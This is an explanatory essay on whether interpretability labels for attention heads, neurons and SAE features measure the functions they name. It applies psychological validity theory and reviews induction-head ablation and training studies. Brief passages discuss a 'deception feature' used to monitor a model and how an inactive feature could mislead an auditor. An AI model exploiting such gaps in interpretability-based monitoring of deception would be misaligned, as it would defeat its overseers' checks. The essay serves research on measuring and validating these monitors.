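# Do automated labels for model components measure the functions they name?

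## What a component label claims, and how a measurement is validated

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior by studying its internal parts. Large language models, the networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain hundreds or thousands of attention heads and often millions of neurons, too many to examine one at a time. Researchers therefore write programs that compute a score for every part, and they name the highest-scoring parts after a function. These names, such as "induction head", "retrieval head", "knowledge neuron" and "deception feature", are functional labels. Other people then rely on the labels, often without having seen the formula for the scores.

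Psychologists can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly, so they infer them from test results. For about a century they have argued over what justifies saying that an anxiety test measures anxiety. They call the property a test is meant to measure its construct, and construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of that construct. For a labelled part of a network, the construct is the function named in the label.

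### The parts that receive labels

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that share one design. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe that design in their survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*. Each layer has an attention block of several attention heads, followed by a feed-forward block. Each block adds its output to the incoming vector, so a running sum, called the residual stream, builds up at every token position from the bottom of the stack to the top. A head in an early layer can influence much later layers through this stream, but later layers can also leave its output unused or cancel it. At the top, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

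An attention head carries information from one token position to another using two separate sets of weights. The QK matrix determines where the head attends, or "reads". It compares the current position with the positions before it and gives each a share of attention, with the shares adding up to one. The OV matrix determines what the head "writes", which is the information it takes from those positions and adds to the residual stream at the current one. A score that uses only attention shares therefore describes where a head reads and contains no information about what it writes.

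A neuron is a single unit in a feed-forward block, with one activation value at each token that is high on some text and near zero on other text. Researchers usually label a neuron by finding what the passages with its highest activations have in common. This method fails on many neurons because they respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to solve this problem. An SAE is a second network trained on the first network's activations. It learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. Researchers hope that a feature, unlike a neuron, will represent one thing. Heads, neurons and SAE features are the three kinds of component that carry functional labels.

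Observation alone cannot show whether a component matters, so researchers also intervene. In ablation, they replace a component's output with zeros or an average value and record what the model can no longer do. In activation patching, they replace it with the values the same component had on a different input. In steering, they push a component's activity or attention in a chosen direction and observe how the model's output changes. Almost any damage makes a model somewhat worse, so a careful ablation study repeats the procedure on a matched random control, which is the same number of components chosen at random from the same layers.

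### Three claims in one name

In an invented example, a researcher runs a model on a thousand code snippets and finds a head that, at nearly every closing bracket, puts most of its attention on the matching opening bracket. She calls it a bracket-matching head. Someone who repeats that name may be making any of three claims.

The weakest claim is that, on the snippets the researcher examined, the head's attention follows the pattern she found. Anyone with the model and the snippets can check this in an afternoon.

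The stronger, causal claim is that the model closes brackets correctly partly because of this head. The attention pattern does not establish this, since the head may write almost nothing into the residual stream, or something that no later layer uses. Ablation is the natural test, but its results also need interpretation. If removing the head increases bracket errors, the head may supply something that every task depends on, or the replacement values may be so unlike normal ones that they disrupt later layers. If errors stay flat, a second head may have taken over its function.

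The strongest claim a label can make is about function, for example that an attention head matches brackets. This claim covers untested inputs and rules out other functions. Suppose the head attends to the most recent unclosed symbol of any kind, including quotation marks. On code snippets full of brackets, the two descriptions predict nearly the same attention, so a researcher cannot choose between them without testing other kinds of text. The head may also match brackets in code but do something unrelated in French prose. This difficulty is called distribution shift, a difference between the inputs used to label a component and the inputs on which someone later relies on the label.

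Safety arguments tend to depend on the function claim. Suppose a company monitors a "deception feature" during a test and finds it inactive. This is evidence of honesty only if the feature activates whenever the model deceives, including in ways absent from the labelling data. A researcher who has found the feature active on passages about lying has established a pattern, and validity theory concerns what more is needed to support the company's inference.

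### What psychologists ask of a test

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to settle what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, set out the most influential part of the answer in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They started from cases where no outside criterion is good enough to check the test against. An employer who wants to predict output need only correlate scores on a block-sorting test with output. A clinician who wants to measure anxiety has no adequate criterion, because every available one (a psychiatrist's rating, a physical symptom) is itself an imperfect sign of anxiety.

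Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a hypothetical test X that correlates at 0.50 with how much a student's palms sweat when he is told he has failed a psychology exam. If X is used only to predict sweating, the coefficient needs no further defence. But if a psychologist says that X measures proneness to anxiety, someone could reply that it might measure academic ambition instead, in which case the correlation should differ when the threat is to the student's money. Cronbach and Meehl also imagine further results. X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and the scores of four diagnostic groups fall in the expected order. Its correlations with social class and vocational aim are negligible, which makes it hard to maintain that X measures ambition. The case for saying that X measures proneness to anxiety rests on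 all of these results together, and the near-zero correlations matter as much as the high ones.

They called the background theory a nomological network, meaning a set of laws that tie the construct to other constructs and, at some points, to observations. A construct with no such ties has no scientific content. Someone who proposes a construct must also describe the network clearly enough for others to reject it. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same data can validate a test for the second and invalidate it for the first. For the bracket-matching head, a network would predict, for example, that ablating the head raises bracket errors but does not affect spelling, that the pattern holds for square brackets and in mathematical text, and that steering the head's attention to the wrong opening bracket makes the model produce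 the wrong closing one. Each prediction could fail, and until someone tests them, the name adds only an expectation to the attention pattern.

Several of the paper's side remarks apply closely to component labels. One concerns a personality scale derived from hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Hunters who had carelessly shot someone also scored high on it, as did professional actors. Cronbach and Meehl challenged the reader to write a short description that covers both groups, and warned that any summary of a mixed list selects some shared properties and implies that new cases with those properties will behave like the old ones. A researcher who describes a neuron from its twenty most activating passages takes the same risk. Cronbach and Meehl also cite tests of "empathy", in which a judge predicted how another person would answer a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis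 of the scoring formula was enough to show, without an experiment, that the result depended on how the judge saw people in general, so it could not be interpreted as skill at understanding a particular person.

Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate a test's degree of validity rather than simply call it valid. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16 per cent (0.40 squared) of the creativity test's reliable variance does not reflect creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, 36 per cent (0.60 squared) is a tentative lower bound on the share that does. This puts the share between 36 and 84 per cent, and more studies would narrow the range. According to Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, few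 researchers follow the advice to quantify validity using such networks of correlations, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Separating the function from the method

Four years later, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned the general advice into a procedure in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They pointed out that every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it. The score on a questionnaire about courage depends partly on courage and partly on how people fill in questionnaires. With one trait and one method, nobody can separate these two influences. They proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and setting out all the correlations in one table.

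They looked for four things in the table. First, measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate well above zero, which is convergent validity. Second, those correlations should be higher than the ones between measures that share neither trait nor method. Third, they should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Fourth, the traits should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever method supplies the scores. The last three concern discriminant validity, which is whether a score stays low for constructs other than the one it names.

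Published tests did badly. In a 1937 study of animal drives, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when the experimenter measured both with an activity wheel, about as high as each measure correlated with itself on a retest (0.83 and 0.92). Hunger on the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger in an obstruction box, so the wheel scores mostly reflected the measurement method. The subtests of a "social intelligence" test correlated less with one another (0.23 to 0.31) than with subtests of ordinary mental alertness.

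The same method can be applied to attention heads, with heads in place of people. Suppose a researcher scores each of 1,000 heads on two functions, using two methods for each function. The functions are induction (continuing a repeated sequence by copying what came next the last time) and retrieval (copying a requested fact out of a long text). One method is an attention score, the share of the head's attention that goes to the token it would need to copy. The other is an ablation effect, the drop in the model's performance on the matching task when the researcher removes the head. She then correlates the four sets of scores across the heads. The numbers in this table are invented.

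| | Induction, attention | Retrieval, attention | Induction, ablation | Retrieval, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction, attention | (0.90) | | | |
| Retrieval, attention | 0.70 | (0.90) | | |
| Induction, ablation | 0.45 | 0.35 | (0.90) | |
| Retrieval, ablation | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.70 | (0.90) |

The values in parentheses are reliabilities, the correlation of each score with itself when she repeats the measurement on fresh prompts. Scores from the two methods correlate at 0.45 for both induction and retrieval. With 1,000 heads, that correlation is far larger than chance would produce, and a paper that reported it alone could present it as confirmation that attention scores pick out the heads that matter.

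The other correlations in the table undermine this result. Attention scores for induction and retrieval correlate at 0.70, so they share 49 per cent of their variance (the correlation squared). The induction attention score shares only about 20 per cent of its variance with another measure of induction. A researcher who labelled the top heads by attention score would therefore give many of the same heads both labels. The scores may reflect something not specific to either function, such as a general tendency to attend sharply to one distant token.

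Induction and retrieval overlap to some extent, with the same heads doing both jobs. The table gives an idea of how much, since real overlap should survive a change of method. The correlation between the two functions is 0.70 when both are measured by the same method and 0.35 when the methods differ, so about half of it comes from the method. Scores for the same function from different methods correlate at 0.45, and the 0.10 margin over 0.35 is the evidence that either score is specific to the function it names. Campbell and Fiske considered it common sense that a measure should agree more with another measure of the same thing than with a measure of something else taken in the same way. The labels fail this test, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.70 respectively.

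The comparison is fair only if the scores are about equally reliable, a condition Campbell and Fiske included, because noise lowers correlations. If each observed score is a true score plus random error, and the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, then reliability is the share of a score's variance that comes from the true score. Random errors increase the variance of each score but not the covariance between them, so the observed correlation equals the correlation between the true scores multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. True scores can correlate at 1 at most, so the observed correlation cannot exceed that square root.

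Now suppose that the attention score still has a reliability of 0.9 but the ablation effect has a reliability of only 0.4, because the drop in performance varies considerably with the prompts and with the values that the experimenter writes over the head's output. The product of the reliabilities is 0.36, so even if attention and ablation measured exactly the same function, they could not be expected to correlate above its square root, 0.6. An observed correlation of 0.45 would then imply a correlation between true scores of 0.45 divided by 0.6, or 0.75. The correlation between the two attention scores, which has a ceiling of 0.9, would rise from 0.70 to 0.78. The corrected correlations are nearly equal, so they would no longer show a clear failure of the attention score.

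Under this assumption, the two ablation scores would each have a reliability of 0.4, so their correlation could not exceed 0.4 if their errors were independent. A correlation of 0.70 would therefore mean that they shared errors, for example because one unlucky choice of overwriting values had distorted both. If a study reports how closely the results of different methods match, but not how consistent each method's own results are, readers can't tell these situations apart.

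### Uses, causes and existence

Later theorists disagreed about what this evidence shows. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) argued that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it, not to the test itself. He applied this principle to any coding of consistent behaviour, including the attributes of objects and institutions, so it covers scores for network components. On this view, a score can be adequate for one purpose and inadequate for another. If the labels are wrong, an engineer who uses them to choose which heads to keep when shrinking a model loses a little accuracy, but an auditor who takes an inactive feature as a sign of honesty may approve a dangerous system. Messick therefore held that general evidence about a score's meaning may need support from evidence about the particular application.

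He also sorted the ways an interpretation can go wrong into two kinds. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out part of the construct. For example, a deception score built from dialogues in which one character lies to another would omit misleading silence and selective truth. In construct-irrelevant variance, the score responds to things outside the construct, as when a deception feature responds to the word "lie" in a sentence about golf. A score can have both faults, and they call for different tests. An experimenter can detect underrepresentation by widening the range of genuine cases, and irrelevant variance by adding cases that resemble the construct only on the surface.

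Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this definition, validation research should focus on how the attribute produces the score, and no longer mainly on correlations with other attributes. *Validity and Truth*, by the same three psychologists, distinguishes validity from validation as one distinguishes truth from verification. A test can be valid before anyone has shown that it is, and supporting studies do not make it valid, however many there are.

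*Validity and Truth* also describes the problem with defining a construct by its test. If a psychologist defines intelligence as whatever an IQ test is expected to yield, the test measures intelligence perfectly, but so does any other test whose construct is defined the same way. Defining an induction head as any head with a high induction score creates the same problem in interpretability. The label cannot be wrong, but it allows no predictions about anything except the score, and a reader who takes "induction" in its ordinary sense will draw conclusions that the definition does not support.

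Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, argues that tests can be valid under the causal definition only if some version of scientific realism is true, meaning that the unobservable attributes in our theories can be real things. For a head or a feature, the definition similarly requires that the model contain a determinate function for the label to refer to. Whether theories made for human test-takers suit networks at all is disputed. A researcher can use many of the same methods without settling these questions, because predictions from a network of laws and comparisons across methods provide evidence against a bad label on any of these accounts of validity.

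### The same ideas in AI benchmarks

AI researchers have so far applied validity theory mainly to benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare whole models. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences. Of these articles, 78.2 per cent defined what they set out to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 per cent offered any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers were lenient about what counted, accepting, for instance, an author's suggestion that the design better captured what users want. Just 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

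Kearns's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), examined the statistical models that researchers use to extract underlying abilities from many benchmark scores. The extracted abilities often turned out to be proxies for model size, since larger models do better at almost everything. Kearns's own model treats size as an influence on abilities and allows for measurement error. It predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than observational scaling laws, which condense many benchmark scores into a few numbers and use those to predict performance on new tasks. Component scores can be confounded in the same way. A head that adds unusually large vectors to the residual stream could show a large ablation effect on every task, whatever its function.

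*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the study most similar to the invented matrix, grouped 56 benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure and correlated their rankings of 53 models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Benchmarks for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge agreed about as well across concepts as within them, and in some cases a shared format, such as multiple choice, mattered more than a shared concept. Accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions meant to reveal social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases. Desai and colleagues interpret weak agreement cautiously, because two benchmarks for the same concept may rest on different, equally defensible ideas of it. The same may be true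 of two methods that select different "retrieval heads".

Researchers have not settled which of the psychologists' theories of validity should guide this work. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, prefers Cronbach and Meehl's. He argues that Messick's account offers little help in working out what a construct such as reasoning means, and that the causal account requires proof that reasoning exists inside a model as a real attribute. He finds that interpretability research has so far provided only fragmentary evidence of this kind, mainly for narrow behaviours such as addition or specific objects such as the Golden Gate Bridge. His objection is weaker for component labels, because many of them name functions about as narrow as those. An experimenter can also read an attention head's weights, redirect its attention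 and measure the effect on the output, so the causal account is more likely to work here than it was for anxiety.

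## Induction heads: the best-supported label

Researchers have tested the label "induction head" in an unusual number of ways. They have examined the heads' weights, tracked the heads during training, removed them from trained models, and altered training to produce more or fewer of them. The label was originally a narrow claim about copying repeated text, but it now also implies the much broader claim that these heads are how a language model learns from its prompt. The evidence for the narrow claim is good, while the broader claim has lost support since 2025.

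### How an induction head copies

If a story mentions "Captain Okafor" and "Captain" appears again pages later, a language model will often predict "Okafor" next, even if that name never occurred in its training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the pattern as "A B ... A", which the model completes with B, and traces this behavior to two attention heads in different layers.

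The earlier one, a previous-token head, attends at every position to the token just before and writes information about that token into the residual stream. The position of "Okafor" therefore carries a record that "Captain" preceded it. The later one is the induction head. At the second "Captain", it matches the current token against those records and so attends to "Okafor". It then writes a vector that raises "Okafor"'s logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

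The rule works for any A and B, so the heads do not depend on a memorised table of word pairs. It also requires at least two layers, because the induction head uses the output of a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

### Prefix matching and copying

An earlier paper from the same group had used the name "induction head" loosely, for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. Analysing weights directly becomes much harder in larger models, so Olsson and colleagues instead defined an induction head by its behaviour, as any head that shows prefix matching and copying on a repeated sequence of random tokens. They then treated the wider role of these heads as a claim that needed evidence. This avoids defining a construct by its test, as long as readers remember that the definition covers only prefix matching and copying.

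Prefix matching concerns where the head reads. The test text is a block of s random tokens followed by the same block again. Nothing the model learned in training helps it predict random tokens, so only the repetition can. At position s + i the model meets the i-th token for the second time. The first occurrence is at position i, and the token to copy is at i + 1. If A(j, k) is the share of attention that the head at position j gives to position k, the score in Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, is

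prefix matching = [A(s+1, 2) + A(s+2, 3) + ... + A(2s−1, s)] / (s − 1)

A head that always puts all its attention on the token to be copied scores 1. With blocks of 50 tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly would score between 0.01 and 0.02. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) found top scores between 0.869 and 0.978 in eight small open models.

A head copies if it directly raises the logit of the token it attends to. Multiplying the head's output by the model's final matrix gives its direct effect on the logit of every token in the vocabulary. A head could pass the first test and fail the copying test, for instance by attending to "Okafor" and lowering its logit.

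Most later studies drop the second test and label heads by attention alone. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) defend this choice in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*. They cite pruning experiments in which copying ability was spread over nearly all heads, so a copying score does little to separate induction heads from the rest. That may be a fair reason to select heads by prefix matching, but it means that researchers now usually assign the label without direct evidence about what the heads output.

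The same name can also refer to different measurements. Doan and colleagues first describe their prefix-matching score as attention to the token that is about to come next, which is the standard version. Their procedure, however, averages the attention that each token gives to its own previous occurrence, which is A(s+i, i) in the notation above instead of A(s+i, i+1). A perfect induction head scores 1 on the standard measure and 0 on this one, while a head that only attends to earlier copies of the current token scores the reverse. Doan and colleagues report that removing three or more top-scoring heads from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B cut its recall on letter-pattern tasks by more than 75 per cent. Because their two descriptions conflict, it is unclear which kind of head they removed. The model also produced broken output after the removal, so some of the loss may be general damage.

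Even papers that use the standard formula report very different distributions of scores. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) reports mean scores between 0.26 and 0.54 for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with most heads in a model scoring about the same. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) describes a long tail of heads with low scores. The two papers cover different models, but the gap is too wide to apply one paper's threshold to the other's scores.

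### The case for a wider role

Olsson and colleagues wanted to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt without changing its weights. They measured it through loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. Their in-context learning score is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th. A more negative score means the model gained more from the extra context.

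"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports on 34 models studied over the course of training and more than 50,000 head ablations. Early in training, models with more than one layer went through an abrupt change in which induction heads formed and most of the in-context learning appeared. Changing the architecture to shift when induction heads could form also shifted when in-context learning improved. In small models, removing the heads at test time greatly reduced in-context learning. Some heads that passed the narrow test of completing repeated sequences of random tokens also seemed to handle more abstract patterns, where the earlier text only resembles the later text. The mechanism suggested how one head could do both. Many of the measurements changed smoothly from small models to large ones.

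In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, this is a nomological network with several links, any of which could have failed. Olsson and colleagues also graded their evidence by model size. For small attention-only models, they rated the evidence that induction heads provide the majority of in-context learning as strong and causal. For large models, they rated it as medium and correlational, and warned that something else emerging at the same point in training could confound it. Later citations often omit these grades.

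*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) supports the mechanism with a method that uses neither attention scores nor ablation. It computes from the weights alone how strongly the directions each head writes to align with the directions each later head reads from. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 heads, the previous-token head aligned better than any other earlier head with each of the five top-scoring induction heads. The calculation did not require specifying which heads to look for. For the narrow label, this is the kind of convergent validity Campbell and Fiske asked for.

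### Function-vector heads

Researchers cast doubt on the broader claim when they compared induction heads with another proposed mechanism. In few-shot learning, the best-known form of in-context learning, the prompt gives several worked examples, such as countries paired with their capitals, and the model applies the pattern to a new case. The model can't copy the answer if the right capital isn't in the prompt. Two research groups had independently proposed that certain heads carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector.

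To score these heads, Yin and Steinhardt first average a head's output over many normal prompts for one task. They then shuffle the example answers in a prompt, so that it no longer demonstrates the task, and replace the head's output with that average. The function-vector score is how much this raises the model's output for the correct answer, averaged over tasks.

They computed both scores in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and took the top 2 per cent of heads on each. The two sets shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the other five. Some of the zeros mean little, because four of the models have 144 heads or fewer, so their top 2 per cent is at most three heads. Two sets chosen at random would overlap by only about 2 per cent on average, so 5 to 15 per cent is more than chance.

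In most of the models, the top function-vector heads scored at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads scored about as high for function vectors. In a model with 1,024 heads, a typical function-vector head would rank between about 50th and 100th for induction. A researcher who labelled the top 2 per cent of heads on each score would therefore give almost no head both labels, but with a 10 per cent cutoff many heads would get both.

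Because of this correlation, earlier ablation studies had given misleading results. When Yin and Steinhardt removed heads by induction score alone, few-shot accuracy fell by more than it did for random heads, as others had found. They then repeated the experiment with the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads left in place. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered it substantially. In their smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

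The comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect. Their score comes from intervening on few-shot prompts, and the outcome is accuracy on few-shot prompts, whereas the induction score comes from attention on random tokens. Part of the advantage could therefore come from the shared method. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks to score and evaluate the heads, which rules out an advantage specific to one task, but the two procedures are still similar.

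Yin and Steinhardt also used a second measure, token-loss difference, which is their name for the loss-based measure that Olsson and colleagues had used. On this measure, the order reversed. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads hurt more than removing function-vector heads, although the gap shrank as model size increased. This reversal would be hard to explain if function-vector scores simply picked out heads that matter for everything.

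The pattern also holds in models that gain depth in other ways. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with two others they trained on the same text. A "grown" model started with four layers and added more by duplicating blocks of layers, and a "looped" model ran one block of layers twice in each pass. In all three, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot performance, and induction heads mattered more for the token-loss measure.

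When Kapl and colleagues removed larger fractions of induction heads, however, the grown and looped models lost more than the ordinary one on both measures. In the grown model, ten of the twelve highest-scoring induction heads descended from just two heads in the original four-layer network. How much a model relies on its induction heads can't be inferred from results on another model of the same size, because the way a model acquired its layers also matters.

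### Training that raises or lowers the score

Ablation acts on a finished model. Two groups intervened earlier, one to produce more induction and the other to suppress it.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models of 0.13 to 1 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with short snippets. Each snippet contained 20 random tokens, a separator, and the same 20 tokens again. The repeated tokens were in the original order for some models, reversed for others, and in either order at random for the rest. The snippets were frequent at first and were phased out by the end of training. All models of the same size were trained with the same amount of computation. Induction scores rose reliably, but this is close to training on the test, since the snippets in the original order have almost the same form as the text used to compute the score.

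Snippet training barely changed few-shot performance. Across 14 standard benchmarks, the best snippet-trained models averaged 22.5 per cent against 22.7 for natural text at the smallest size (with reversed snippets), 23.9 against 23.6 at the middle size (original order), and 24.3 against 24.2 at the largest (random order). A benefit would be hard to detect in these averages, because the set includes four-option tests such as MMLU, where guessing scores 25 per cent. On a second set of simpler tasks, though, the largest model trained only on natural text did best. When Sabry and Belz removed the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer, the natural-text models had the largest relative drop in performance, so the training that raised the induction score had also made the models less dependent on those heads.

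Şahin and colleagues did the reverse during training by ignoring the model's errors on every token it could have predicted from an earlier occurrence of the same token pair. This removed the reward for copying on 31.7 per cent of tokens. Their billion-parameter model was 66 per cent less accurate at repeating random sequences than a normally trained one. Ignoring errors on the same number of randomly chosen tokens barely reduced accuracy. After 5,000 training steps, this control model's accuracy was 93.5 per cent, compared with 93.7 per cent for the normally trained model and 13.3 per cent for the model with copying suppressed.

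They then tested few-shot tasks in which the model has to generate the answer, such as naming a capital or translating a word. Over 34 tasks, the copying-suppressed model averaged 19.5 per cent and the normal model 20.6. Some of the normal model's score came from repeating answers that appeared among the examples. With those answers excluded, the suppressed model scored higher, at 22.1 per cent against 15.1. The suppressed model still had some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones, and the main comparison used only one training run per condition. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that few-shot learning grows out of a strong copying mechanism.

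The experiment also explains much of the original evidence. Token-loss difference jumped in the normal model, as Olsson and colleagues had reported, but got worse over training in the suppressed model. When Şahin and colleagues recomputed it only at positions where copying could not supply the answer, the jump disappeared and the two models no longer differed significantly. Ordinary text contains so much repetition that token-loss difference largely measures copying. Its close connection with induction heads is therefore strong evidence that they copy, but weak evidence about their role in anything else that people call in-context learning.

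### Removing the high scorers

The narrow causal claim is that these heads cause models to copy repeated text. Bajaj and colleagues tested this by giving larger models a list of 500 common words in random order, followed by one word from the middle of the list. They measured the probability the model gave to the word that had come next in the list. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that probability fell from 0.0042 with one top-scoring head removed to 0.0002 with 100 removed. Removing 100 low-scoring heads usually increased it. Llama-3.1-8B's heads had higher average induction scores than Qwen's, but the model showed hardly any preference for the next word even with all its heads intact.

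Removing a single head may have little effect. Saldaña Ulloa removed only the top-scoring head from each of several models and compared the result with that for 24 randomly chosen heads. The loss of copying was clear in three models but weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. In one of the three, EleutherAI's Pythia-160m, removing the head did not impair the model's ability to distinguish real words from illegal letter strings, which is useful discriminant evidence.

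Wang's results depended heavily on the model. Each prompt contained 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and Wang measured copying as the drop in loss from the first block to the second. Wang removed at once the five heads with the highest attention scores, replacing their outputs with average values. Wang had also grouped each model's heads by how their weights aligned, and one group contained most or all of the top five. The table shows the share of copying lost after each removal. The last column shows the result for random heads from outside that group, equal in number to the whole group.

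| Model | Heads in model | Heads in group | Five top scorers removed | Rest of group removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 30 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2-medium | 384 | 47 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2-large | 720 | 184 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 144 | 32 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 144 | 25 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 443 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 2.9% |

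GPT-2-medium is the clearest case of redundancy. Its five top-scoring heads seem almost irrelevant to copying, while the other 42 heads in the group account for three quarters of it. Wang connects this with earlier findings of backup heads, self-repair and multiple circuits for one task. A simpler explanation may partly account for the result, which is that the cut-off may have left many genuine induction heads in place, since five heads are 3.5 per cent of GPT-2 small but only 1.3 per cent of GPT-2-medium. The cut-off can't fully explain the result, because five heads are an even smaller share of Pythia-2.8B and removing them still eliminated 41.3 per cent of the copying.

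The percentages also make some effects look smaller than they are. In GPT-2-medium, removing the five heads raised the loss on the repeated block from 0.20 to 0.62, so the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell from about 0.82 to 0.54. That counts as 4.7 per cent only because the loss on random tokens is so high, at 12.6. In GPT-2 small, the same removal raised the loss to 7.65, which corresponds to a probability below 0.001.

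The figure of 63.7 per cent for GPT-Neo is weak support for the label, because a set of random heads destroyed 63.5 per cent. That set had 32 heads, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. A second set of 32, matched to the group layer by layer as far as possible, destroyed 97.1 per cent. Copying in this model seems to break under almost any large intervention, and Wang treats the result as a caveat rather than as evidence. GPT-2 small is the only model in which Wang compared the five heads with random sets of five from the same layers. Those sets destroyed 0.5 per cent at the median and 1.4 per cent at most, which makes the 60.8 per cent for the five heads convincing.

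Removing the previous-token head alone from GPT-2 small reduced copying by only 1.9 per cent, although the mechanism needs the information this head writes. Other heads presumably supply the same information.

### When the ablation measures the wrong thing

These results all assume that the experimenter removed the intended head. While auditing existing code, Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a case where this was false. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, and each head produces 64 numbers. The model joins these into a list of 768 numbers, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. Every number in that result mixes the outputs of all 12 heads.

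To remove one head, the experimenter has to set its 64 numbers to zero before the multiplication. The faulty code set 64 numbers to zero afterwards, which deleted a slice of every head's contribution and left most of the target head's in place. The code ran without an error message and produced a plausible ranking of heads. Huang computed the effect of each of the 144 heads both ways, and the two sets of effects correlated at 0.057. None of the five most important heads under one method were in the top five under the other.

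Unreliable measurement can't explain such a low figure, because the correct method ranked the heads almost identically on two separate halves of the prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.974. Huang found the same mismatch in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, where the correlation was 0.001. Readers can't detect this error from the published numbers alone, so any study that reports whether labelled heads matter should include a test of its ablation code.

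Huang also shows how the outcome measure can hide an effect. GPT-2 small got 99.5 per cent of the copying prompts right. When accuracy is this close to the ceiling, ablation can substantially lower the probability of the right word without changing the model's first choice, so accuracy stays the same. On a control task, adding two numbers up to 20, the model got 0.0 per cent right, so ablation couldn't lower its accuracy. Such floor effects are especially harmful to discriminant evidence, because they make a head whose removal damages everything appear to affect only copying.

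Huang therefore used the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, which can change in both cases. He used half the copying prompts to select the five heads whose individual removal did the most harm, then tested those heads on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability of the correct answer by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for heads drawn at random and 0.051 for heads drawn at random from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind had an average drop as large as that of the selected five.

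It is much less clear whether the five heads were specific to copying. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on addition by 0.139, but 7.8 per cent of random draws produced a difference at least as large. In the one larger run that Huang had committed in advance to reporting, the difference shrank to 0.056, and the share of random draws that did at least as well rose to 27.4 per cent. In DistilGPT2, by contrast, the effect was clearly specific to copying. Addition is also a weak comparison, even with a continuous measure, because GPT-2 small can't add. A fall in the probability of the correct sum therefore doesn't show that the model has lost an ability.

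### Two lists of five heads

Wang and Huang each name five heads in GPT-2 small that stand out for copying, but the two lists have no head in common. Wang's are L5H1 (layer 5, head 1, counting from zero), L5H5, L6H9, L7H2 and L7H10. Huang's are L0H0, L0H7, L0H10, L1H3 and L11H0.

Three of the five heads on Huang's list cannot be induction heads because they are in the first layer, where there is no earlier previous-token head for them to read from. These three may supply basic information about the tokens that later heads need for copying and many other tasks, which would fit with the weak evidence for specificity. Huang does not claim that the five heads compute induction.

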